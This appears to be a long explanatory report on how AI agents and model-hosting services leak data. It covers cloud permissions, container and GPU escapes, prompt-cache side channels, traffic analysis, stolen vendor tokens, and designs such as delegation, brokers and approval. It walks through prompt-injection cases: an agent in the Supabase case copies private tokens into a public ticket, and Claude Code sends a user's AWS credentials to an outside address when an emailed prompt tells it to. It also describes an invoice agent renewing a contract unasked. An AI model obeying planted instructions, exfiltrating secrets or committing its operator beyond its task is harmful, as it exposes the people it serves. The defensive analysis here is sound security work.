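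### Insecure defaults or intended behaviour?

Unit 42 considers the default permissions at AWS and Google too broad for safe use. Both companies have mostly answered that customers are responsible for narrowing them.

The providers are right that a role can be dangerous even if it isn't defective. Most of these attacks used permissions that the provider had granted on purpose, and only the customer knows which of its buckets an agent needs. AWS similarly says that no single least-privilege policy for deploying agents fits every project, because the permissions depend on what the project contains. Google had also disclosed part of the problem in *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, an earlier Chinese edition of Google Cloud's access guide, which warned that service agents' permissions could include reading all Cloud Storage and BigQuery data in the project.

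But this argument does not justify the toolkit's role. AWS could not predict which services a customer's code would call, but the toolkit created the agent's memory store and image repository itself, so it could have named them in the policy. Google's per-agent identity limits an agent to its own sessions and memories by default, which shows that a hosting service can restrict access this way without knowing what the agent is for.

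The researchers are also right that customers cannot easily manage permissions they do not see. To find the default service agent in Google's console, a customer has to tick a box to include accounts that Google set up. Some defaults also conflict with the providers' own advice. AWS, for example, advises against giving an agent more privileges than the people who can invoke it, but an account-wide role will often have more.

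It is not obvious how Google distinguishes a flaw from intended behaviour. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail*, Google fixed an earlier Dialogflow problem that let someone who could edit one agent's webhooks (its connections to outside programs) use the service agent's token to gain project-level access. In March 2026 it patched a flaw in playbook imports that could let a user with certain roles take over a project. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) rates that flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. XM Cyber's first route similarly lets someone with permission to edit an agent gain wider access to the project.

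One possible difference is that Agent Engine exists to run developers' code under an attached account, so anyone who can update that code can expect to use the account. This defence is much weaker for the Ray finding, because a company that gives someone a role called "Viewer" has no reason to expect that the person can run commands as an administrator. The company can hardly configure its systems to avoid a risk that the role's name hides.

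None of these reports documents a real theft. Varonis and Google know of no attack that used Rogue Agent, and the other findings come from tests by researchers. However, thefts from an AgentCore agent's memory could have gone unnoticed, because AWS's standard activity log does not record reads of that memory unless the customer has turned on additional logging.

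## Can data leak to other customers or through the hosting company?

A company can limit its agent's permissions and still lose data through the service that hosts the agent. Agents from many customers often run on the same machines, send prompts to the same model servers and have their credentials stored by the same vendor. The clearest cases of theft involved vendors that stored credentials for many customers. Most of the evidence about shared machines and shared caches comes from researchers' tests.

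### Shared machines

Cloud providers mainly use virtual machines and containers to separate customers' programs. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine between several virtual machines. A container is lighter, packaging a program with its own files but sharing an operating system kernel with other containers on the same machine. A program in a container also needs help from the host machine to use a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models.

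The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides this help. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, let a container take over its host:

1. A customer supplies a container image, which can set environment variables as well as contain programs.
2. When the container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host, outside the container and with high privileges.
3. The helper inherited the image's environment variables, including one that makes a Linux program load extra code.
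4. The helper was working in the container's own folder, so it could load code that the customer had put there. That code then ran with full control of the host.

A malicious customer could then have read or altered the data and models of every other customer on the machine. Wiz demonstrated the takeover by writing a file to a host, but does not describe using it against a cloud provider. Wiz reported the flaw through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin in July that gave it a severity rating of 9.0 out of 10.

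According to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*, Wiz estimated that about 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable. The share of customers who could have lost data to another customer is not necessarily the same, because a company that runs only its own containers on its own machines has no other customers there to attack it. The danger was greatest at services that let customers upload containers and run them on shared GPUs.

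Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024. It had also examined hosted model platforms, including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and found that container escapes at Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean gave access to sensitive customer data. Such platforms are exposed because they run customers' code as a service. Wiz advises them to supplement containers with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

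Virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a kernel flaw let a virtual machine read its host's memory in live sandboxes at the hosting company Vercel. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests, but reading the host's memory can be enough to leak data, because it may contain other customers' data.

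Attackers can also exploit weaknesses in the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits change in neighbouring ones. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a Rowhammer attack that bypassed the GPU's error correction and gained administrator rights on the host. The RTX A6000 is a workstation card, so the result does not show that the GPUs in large data centres are vulnerable.

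On December 6, 2026, the cloud provider NHN Cloud announced that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break through its isolation. The company runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the attackers breached containers and a hypervisor and installed malware. NHN Cloud found signs that some customers' machines on the compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. It has not confirmed that personal data was leaked, but it is sending data-leak notices to affected customers.

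NHN Cloud has not named the flaws. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), NVIDIA had disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in its GPU drivers and related software on September 30, and 63 of the 98 in the display driver had a high severity rating. The attackers may have used one of these on machines that still lacked the update, or an unreported flaw.

### Shared prompt caches

Customers can also learn about each other without breaking any barrier, because model servers reuse computation from earlier prompts. A server must process the whole prompt before it can write the first word of an answer. For each token, it calculates intermediate values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the server can store the values for those tokens from the first prompt and reuse them for the second. This is called prompt caching,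 and it makes the second prompt faster and cheaper to process.

Suppose a law firm's AI assistant begins each request with a confidential contract. A rival who has obtained a copy sends the contract to the same model and gets an unusually fast response. If the provider shares its cache between customers, the rival can infer that somebody else sent the same text recently. The rival does not learn who sent it or any wording that was not in the copy.

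*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt that began with the same 95%. Because the letters were random, an unrelated customer was extremely unlikely to have sent the same text. The researchers compared response times for the second account's prompts with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each.

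The researchers detected caching at eight providers and cache sharing between unrelated customers at seven. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure were among the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The chat models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as OpenAI and Anthropic had documented. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

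### Gateways that bring sharing back

Many developers use a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several model providers. Each developer has a separate account with the gateway, but the gateway often uses a single account with each provider. The provider then treats all of the gateway's customers as one organisation and lets them share a cache.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested the gateway OpenRouter for cache sharing between accounts in November and December 2025. Fahey found no sharing when he called OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, but detected it at all three through OpenRouter. Groq's responses showed sharing in every test that reported cached tokens, while OpenAI's showed it in only 4.8% of tests. The sharing disappeared when each customer gave OpenRouter their own key for the provider.

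An attacker may not need to time anything. Providers charge less for cached tokens, so many state in each response how many tokens came from the cache. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, used this number in a test with two customers of the same gateway, whom they call Alice and Bob. They got the following result with OpenAI through each of five open-source gateways:

| Request | Tokens read from the cache |
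|---|---:|
| Alice sends a long random text | 0 |
| Bob sends the same text | 1,408 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 |
| Bob sends an unrelated text | 0 |

The second row shows the leak, and the last two are controls. Alice's repeat confirms that the cache was working, and Bob's unrelated text confirms that the number does not appear for every prompt. Anthropic's API gave the same pattern when the requests enabled caching. By default, none of the five gateways used separate provider credentials for each customer.

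Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter with models from a ranking for the week ending August 1, 2026. Of 28 closed models, 12 had at least one route that shared a cache between accounts. These 12 carried about a third of the 28 models' traffic. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, and the other 15 either gave inconclusive results or weren't tested. A model can have several routes, so the share of requests exposed is unknown.

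A large gateway cannot solve the problem by opening an account for each customer. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and customers cannot create additional API organisations themselves. Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace, but limits an organisation to 100 workspaces. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud separate caches for Anthropic's models only by organisation.

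Gu and colleagues recommended separate caches for each user, expecting to keep much of the saving because different users would rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. That assumption is doubtful for coding agents, because every user of a particular agent may send the same long instructions before any private text. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public sets of such instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens, a common minimum for caching. In their cost model, completely separate caches cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions raised the cost by 1.7% to 2.5%.

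That second arrangement needs a label for each customer, which the provider must enforce whenever it reads or writes the cache. None of the providers that Sun and colleagues measured offered one. In their tests, an OpenAI field worked this way, but OpenAI documents it as a way to route requests, not as a security control.

Companies that run their own model servers face the same decision. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) notes that deployments of common server programs such as vLLM share the cache between tenants, and confirms the timing difference on vLLM. vLLM has a setting that separates tenants' caches. *Mirage* (2026) points out that giving each user a separate cache removes the timing signal between users but loses the savings from shared prompt beginnings.

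### Can an attacker reconstruct a prompt?

In principle, an attacker who knows how a prompt begins could guess the next token, check whether it is cached and continue from there. Gu and colleagues could not make this work. One wrong token makes every later guess fail, and they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. Each guess also enters the cache, so a later match may come from the attacker's own request.

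Sun and colleagues overcame these difficulties in one favourable case. They sent each guess in two contexts, only one of which the "victim" had used, and compared the numbers of cached tokens. On one commercial route, they recovered eight consecutive words that they had planted from another account. Each word was one of four options, so there were 65,536 possible sequences. The experiment took 258 requests, about half of them for a control run without the victim's text.

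Stealing a customer's password with this method would be much harder. Recovering eight words, with 2,048 possibilities for each, would take 98,370 requests, and the victim's text would have to stay in the cache throughout. Some routes report cached tokens only in blocks of 128, which hides most correct guesses. The researchers found no stable commercial setting for recovering arbitrary text and did not test whether the method could recover credentials. Checking whether somebody has sent a known document is therefore a much more realistic threat.

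### Encrypted traffic

Someone who can watch a customer's internet connection may learn about a conversation without having any account with the provider. Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so that users can start reading before it is complete. Encryption hides the words, but usually not their length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

An internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the size of each message and the time between messages. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an earlier study by Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%.

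Some providers group tokens, which makes it harder to reconstruct the words. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could still recognise the topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses.

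The classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the models on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of target conversations found). McDonald and Bar Or then projected that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, the classifiers for these 17 models would have 100% precision at settings that caught 5% to 20% of those conversations.

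That 100% is less certain than it looks. In the researchers' results, precision drops from 100% straight to 10.5% or less, with no values between. The numbers fit a test set with a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343. If a classifier catches half the target conversations and raises one false alarm in that set, the projected precision is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) ≈ 10.5%

A result of 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms among a few thousand questions. An internet provider watching millions of conversations might still get many false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively. They also tested only one topic, so the results may differ for subjects that are harder to distinguish from ordinary conversation.

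OpenAI, and later Azure, began adding random text of varying length to each part of a streamed response (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on Azure, although this padding lowered the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Both can be true because the score comes from a test in which nearly half the conversations were about the target topic. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% for Azure's GPT-4o mini, but at the setting that caught a tenth of the target conversations, only a projected 2.3% of the conversations it flagged would be about the target topic.

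Grouping tokens also helps, but how much varies between models. Sending fake messages among the real ones disguises both size and timing, but produces two to three times as much traffic. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that none of these measures removes the leak completely. Some providers refused to make changes, and several did not reply.

The companies known to have responded to the cache and traffic findings have made these changes:

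| Company | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Embedding model shared its cache between customers | Fixed before the audit's publication in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Message sizes revealed topics | Random padding, August 2025 |
| xAI | Message sizes revealed topics | Fix in August 2025 |
| Mistral | Message sizes revealed topics | Random padding, September 2025 |
| Microsoft Azure | Message sizes revealed topics | Random padding, October 2025 |
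| OpenRouter | Customers shared caches through its provider accounts | Acknowledged Fahey's report; Sun and colleagues still found sharing in 2026 |

Agents also produce distinctive traffic, because they call the model repeatedly and pause while their tools run. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded groups of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic with up to 90.7% accuracy, but the observer had to know the ten kinds in advance and have examples of each. The researchers ran the models on their own server, so the experiment does not test the fixes that commercial providers have made.

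### Credentials held by vendors

A thief who breaks into a vendor's store of credentials can get access to many customers' data at once, whereas an observer who recognises a topic has none of the data.

Hugging Face runs a service called Spaces, where users can host AI applications they build and store the keys those applications need as "secrets". In June 2024, the company disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to these secrets and advised affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the intruders took or used every secret. Hugging Face had to treat the keys as exposed because a copied key looks the same as an untouched one. The company suffered another intrusion in July 2026.

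Drift is a chat assistant for company websites, sold by Salesloft. Many customers had used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own clients. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organisations. They then searched the exported records for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords that people had written in support requests.

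Salesforce accepted the attackers' requests because the tokens were valid, so the attackers did not have to trick the chat assistant or find a flaw in Salesforce. Customers' passwords and login checks offered little protection, because the tokens let Drift connect without a person logging in. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20, but this could not recover the records already exported or disable any other credentials in them.

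An agent vendor is in the same position as Drift if it stores a working token for every customer's mailbox, files and database. The damage from a theft depends on how many tokens are stored together and what each one gives access to. A customer can't control how the vendor stores its tokens, but it can reduce the damage it would suffer by connecting the agent to fewer systems and granting it narrower access.

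### Exposed logs and ordinary retention

A thief may not need a credential if the vendor leaves its records open. The DeepSeek database that researchers found in January 2025 required no password, so anyone who discovered its address could read its logs. DeepSeek closed it after they reported it. Stronger passwords or better settings would not have helped DeepSeek's users prevent the exposure, because the logs belonged to DeepSeek.

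Providers also keep prompts and responses deliberately. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms allowed it to keep API data for up to 30 days to investigate abuse, or longer if the law required it. That May, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered API customers unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data. OpenAI's general obligation to keep new data ended that September.

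A company may therefore keep data longer than its stated retention period. Retention periods can also differ between a company's chatbot and its API, or between the model's developer and a cloud provider that offers the same model. A month's retention matters little for temporary cloud credentials, but an ordinary API key may still work when someone obtains the log, and medical or financial records remain sensitive for years.

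## Whose permissions should the model act with?

A company that connects an agent to its systems has to decide which account the agent's requests will come from. It has three main options:

| Design | What limits a request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One powerful identity that all users share | Permissions broad enough for anything any user might ask | Any user, or any text the agent reads, may be able to reach everything |
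| A narrow identity for the agent | Permissions chosen for the agent's job | People can use permissions through the agent that they lack themselves |
| The permissions of the person it serves | What that person could do directly | A person with broad access gives the agent broad access |

The shared identity is the easiest to set up, because the developer stores one credential and users don't have to authorise anything.

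A narrow identity exposes less, but its permissions stay the same whoever is asking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account has permission to, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

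If the agent acts with the user's permissions, that request fails, because the user could not have deleted the logs directly. This design gives little protection when the user is an administrator, and it doesn't suit an agent that checks servers overnight with no user present. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving even an agent that acts for people its own identity, so that the company can see what the agent did and set limits on it.

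### Delegated access, step by step

Delegated access lets a program act for someone without knowing their password, commonly through a token issued under the OAuth 2.0 standard. AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* describes two ways for an agent to get a token. With the client credentials grant, the agent authenticates as itself and no user takes part. With the authorization code grant, the user logs in to a service such as Google Calendar and approves the access the agent requested. The service then issues a one-time code, which the agent's host program exchanges for a token.

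It would be tedious to ask for consent at every internal system. A company can instead use OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a standard for trading one token for another, often with a narrower purpose. Suppose Ana, who works in sales, asks an agent when a client's contract is due for renewal:

1. Ana signs in through her company's identity provider. The application receives a token that identifies her, usually under OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth.
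2. The application sends her question and the token to the agent's host program, which checks that the token is genuine and still valid.
3. The host program sends Ana's token to an authorization server, together with proof of the agent's own identity. It asks for a token that can only read from the contracts system.
4. The authorization server checks that this agent may act for Ana. It issues a token that names both of them and expires after, say, ten minutes.
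5. The host program attaches the new token to its request. The contracts system checks what Ana and the agent may each open, and refuses anything else.

The agent can then do only what all three limits allow:

agent's access = Ana's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ token's scope

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". If Ana can read and edit 300 contracts, but the agent's token allows only reading, the agent can read those 300 contracts but not edit them.

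Naming both identities also keeps the records clear. If the token named only Ana, the contracts system's log would show the agent's actions as hers.

An agent can call a tool without passing on the user's identity. AWS's *Security and access controls* explains that this happens in Harness, AgentCore's managed agent loop, when callers authenticate with AWS's own signed requests. Harness passes on a user's identity only if the caller presents a suitable token from an identity provider. A company could therefore know who called the agent while its tools receive only a shared identity. Customers must also make sure that each session belongs to the right user.

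Delegation is harder to trace when one agent hands work to another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against letting agents change their own privileges. They also say an agent may delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

### A support agent with 200 customers

Suppose a company has 200 customers and keeps 100 records on each: 40 support messages, 10 orders and 50 billing entries. Its support agent serves one customer at a time. An attacker gets an instruction into something the agent reads, and the agent obeys it. The number of records within reach depends on the agent's permissions:

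| What the agent can read | Customers | Records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything, through a shared database role | 200 | 20,000 |
| Messages and orders only, through its own narrow role | 200 | 10,000 |
| Everything about the current customer, through that customer's token | 1 | 100 |
| The current customer's messages and orders only | 1 | 50 |

Replacing the shared role with a customer token reduces the number of records the model can reach by 99.5%. The benefit is greater if the attacker is a customer who typed the instruction into their own support chat, because the model can then reach only that customer's records.

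However, these numbers are for one session. If the attacker plants the instruction in a help article that the agent reads in every conversation, each additional customer who asks a question exposes another 100 records. Once all 200 customers have asked one, the attacker could have all 20,000 records. The token still slows the theft, which gives the company more time to notice it.

The limit must also come from the customer's login. If the model fills in the customer number and the database accepts any number, planted text can make the model enter another customer's.

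### The Supabase case

A database can enforce this kind of limit through row-level security, rules that determine which rows of a table each user can see. The database host Supabase offers this feature, but in 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack in which the rules gave no protection because the agent used an administrative key. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

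An attacker filed a support ticket that contained instructions for an AI agent. A developer then asked the agent in the code editor Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent connected through Supabase's MCP server with the `service_role` key, which bypasses row-level access rules. Following the ticket's instructions, it read a private table of access tokens and posted the contents as a new message on the ticket, where the attacker could read them by refreshing the page. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the theft took two database queries.

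Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) rejects the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the database enforced its rules, which exempted the key. Supabase also wrote that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

Acting with the user's permissions would not have prevented this attack if the developer could read the private table. The agent needed an account with narrower permissions than the developer's, such as one that could read tickets but could not read access tokens.

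Read-only access would have stopped the attack as General Analysis demonstrated it, but only at the last step:

| Step | With read-only access |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the planted instructions | Still happens |
| The agent reads the private table | Still happens, unless the read-only account is barred from that table |
| The tokens enter the context window | Still happens if the agent can read the table |
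| The agent writes the tokens into the ticket | Fails |
| The agent sends the tokens out with another tool, such as a web request | Still possible if it has such a tool |

Supabase therefore calls prompt injection its main concern, even in read-only mode. It also recommends limiting the server to one project, since otherwise the server can reach every project in the account. That limit would not have helped here, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database.

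Both settings are part of the web address that the agent's program uses to reach the server. In its documentation, Supabase tells developers who set up OAuth access manually to grant write access to every available scope, because the server does not yet support finer-grained scopes. Someone who stole the resulting token could presumably connect without the read-only setting.

Supabase's main advice is to connect agents to a test database rather than to production data (the live data of real customers). It admits that many people who build software with AI work directly on the production database, so the people most at risk may be the least likely to follow it.

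### Searching company documents

Many companies have an assistant that answers questions from their internal documents. A program reads the documents in advance, splits them into passages and stores these in an index. This program usually needs very broad access. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches the index and adds the best matches to the context window. If the search isn't limited to documents the employee is allowed to read, a trainee's question about pay could bring up the directors' contracts.

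The indexing program can copy each document's permissions into the index, but the copies go out of date. Suppose the program updates the index every Sunday and a manager removes Ben from a confidential project on Monday. Ben could still find the project's files through the assistant until the next update. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about the same problem in agents that check permissions only at start-up, and recommend checking each request.

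A search tool can use the copied permissions to narrow the matches, then check with the document system that Ben can still open each remaining document. This second check makes every search slower. It has to happen before the passages enter the context window, because the model can repeat or paraphrase anything there.

Even correct permissions don't protect documents that employees have overshared. Someone may have given the whole company access to a salary spreadsheet years ago, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where it was. An assistant can find it for any employee who asks a related question, so the company needs to look for overshared files before it turns the assistant on. Correct permissions don't stop planted instructions either. In EchoLeak, Copilot was retrieving documents for an employee who could already open them, so the attack did not depend on a permission error.

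An answer can also be more sensitive than any of the documents it draws on. A list of cancelled meetings, a travel booking and a lawyer's invoice might together reveal a planned takeover. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, ask how an organisation should decide whether a user may see such a combined answer, but don't offer a solution.

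### Checks outside the model

A developer can narrow an agent's access further by replacing its general database role with a few fixed operations. The support agent might be able to show the current customer's orders and reply to the current ticket, but not write its own database queries. The program running these operations takes the customer number from the login. Planted text can still make the agent misuse an operation, for example by sending a false reply, but no operation reads the billing table. However, the agent cannot answer a question the developer did not anticipate, even if the answer is in the database.

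Policy rules can add limits that depend on the details of a request. AWS customers can route an agent's tool calls through AgentCore Gateway, which checks each one against rules in Cedar or Dogwood, two languages for writing such policies. AWS explains that the rules can cover who is calling, what they want to do, under which conditions and with which arguments. In plain English, rules for refunds might look like this:

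```
Allow    refund   if the caller works in support
                  and the amount is 100 euros or less
Forbid   refund   if the order belongs to a different customer
```

Under Cedar, a request fails unless a rule allows it, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that allow it. The gateway checks the model's refund request against the rules before the refund tool runs. Even if planted text changes what the model requests, it can't change the rules.

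These rules cover only the tools behind the gateway. If the agent can also run commands that reach the same database, it can bypass the rules. Developers also need to check the caller's request. AWS warns that someone who can set certain model options in Harness could have a signed request, including the session's credentials, sent to an address of their choice. It advises developers to remove these options from requests by people they don't fully trust.

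A permitted action can still be outside the agent's task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The rules may allow the supplier and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract. The company could add a rule for renewals, but it would have to foresee the problem first.

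Organisations can also set denials that apply across many accounts, which AWS calls service control policies. These policies grant no permissions, but their denials override whatever an agent's role allows. A company could use one to keep every agent away from payroll storage, even if a developer gives an agent an overly broad role by mistake. The policies are usually too coarse to separate one customer's database records from another's.

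### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule that Microsoft recommends for code-review pipelines, offers a simple test of whether an agent can safely work without supervision. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrusted input.
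- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised through human approval or another reliable check. It can also start a new session with an empty context window, which removes any instructions planted in the old one.

Meta illustrates the rule with three hypothetical agents:

| Agent | Properties | How the developer restricts the third |
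|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't open web addresses that it has composed itself |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and the agent has little private data |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter checks who wrote each piece of material before the agent reads it |

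An agent can also change properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change must be one-way, because instructions from a web page may still be in the context window.

Like Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule turns matters of degree into yes-or-no questions. A colleague's e-mail may seem trustworthy, but someone else may have taken over the account, or the colleague may have forwarded a stranger's message. The rule also treats access to 100 customer records the same as access to 20,000, so it can't replace least privilege, as Meta acknowledges.

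The rule also does not prevent accidental leaks. Glow discovered that coding agents had published screenshots on GitHub. These agents could have done so while working only on their own company's code. The rule would have permitted this, because the agents would have had private data and a way to publish it but no untrusted input. Meta states that the rule is not enough to protect against agents' mistakes.

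### Approval and other costs

Human approval is often the last safeguard when a task needs all three properties, but people may approve requests without reading them, and part of a request may be off screen. Supabase recommends approving each tool call manually but warns that user fatigue "will happen". If an agent makes 60 tool calls in an hour and each takes 20 seconds to check, the user would spend 20 minutes checking them and would probably soon want to approve every call automatically.

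People will probably review each approval request more carefully if they get fewer of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest requiring it where mistakes could do serious harm, such as when an agent sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. OpenAI says reviewers should see what the action will do, what it will affect and where any data will go. The advice is sensible, but none of these organisations reports how often people catch harmful requests.

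Approval can also come too late. If a person approves only outgoing messages, the agent may read a sensitive file into its context window before anyone reviews its actions. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

Every restriction also makes some legitimate work harder. An agent that investigates faults may need logs from systems nobody could have listed in advance. Meta concedes that some background tasks fit its rule poorly because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI warns that people may switch to tools their company does not oversee if the controls get in the way too often.

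Temporary permissions are a reasonable compromise for such tasks. The fault-finding agent could start with access to one system and request an hour's access to another if it finds evidence that the fault is there. The agent then has less access between investigations. An attacker could still take anything the temporary permission covers during that hour, so the permission has to be narrow.

### Official guidance and current practice

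Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, announced on May 1 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), is stricter than Meta's or OpenAI's. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would rule out a support agent that reads billing records, even one with a narrow token. Organisations that use agents for such work can still follow the guidance's more specific advice, such as giving each agent its own identity and replacing permanent secrets with temporary ones.

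NIST has not settled how to apply least privilege to agents. In their February draft, Booth and colleagues asked how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They listed existing standards that might help, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities. The draft received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

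NIST had also asked for views on agent security more generally. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which matter for any design that relies on delegation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for systems that manage agents' identities.

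There is little direct evidence of how many deployed agents have more access than they need. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* reports that 63% of organisations cannot enforce limits on what their agents are used for, 60% cannot quickly stop a misbehaving agent and 55% cannot isolate AI systems from the wider network. Kiteworks sells data-security products, and its figures do not measure agents' permissions. An organisation without these controls could still have given its agents very little access. A better measurement would compare the permissions each agent has with the ones it uses over several months.

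## Can the model do its work without seeing the secret or reaching the open internet?

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a credential, but an agent that holds the credential can still give it away. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher e-mailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the machine's AWS credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts.

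The instruction came from Claude's own user, so the model and its filters had little basis for flagging it. Anthropic concludes that only the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the file out of reach or blocking the outgoing request. A credential broker is one way to keep the file out of reach, and egress control blocks the request.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a trusted component that holds the secret and adds it to approved requests. Suppose an agent has to read the bug reports in a company's private GitHub repository:

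1. An administrator stores a GitHub token with the broker, along with the one address where the broker may use it.
2. The host program tells the model that a connection called "GitHub" exists, but does not give it the token.
3. The agent requests the bug reports through that connection.
4. The request leaves the sandbox without a token and reaches the broker, which compares its destination with the approved address.
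5. If they match, the broker adds the token and forwards the request. Otherwise it withholds the token.
6. GitHub returns the bug reports, and the broker passes them to the agent.

The reports enter the context window but the token does not, so the token can't end up in the transcript, the model provider's logs or the agent's memory. An attacker who takes control of the model also can't make it reveal the token.

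Many command-line programs won't start unless an environment variable contains a key. A broker can set the variable to a meaningless placeholder, which the program puts in its request. A proxy (a program that outgoing traffic passes through) then replaces the placeholder with the real key. In Docker's sandboxes, the placeholder is a value such as `proxy-managed`, according to Docker's *Credentials*.

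A placeholder does not work when a program needs the real key for a calculation. For example, a program that signs an AWS request with a placeholder produces an invalid signature. For such tasks, OpenAI advises developers to keep the key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation.

A broker can also leak secrets in two less obvious ways. First, some services accept a long-lived key and return a temporary token. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that its broker changes only outgoing requests, so the new token reaches the sandbox in the reply. Second, the same broker by default replaces placeholders in the body of a request as well as in its headers. If planted text made the agent post its placeholder as a GitHub comment, the published comment could contain the real token. Limiting replacement to headers would prevent this, and most services read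 keys from there anyway.

### Testing a broker from inside

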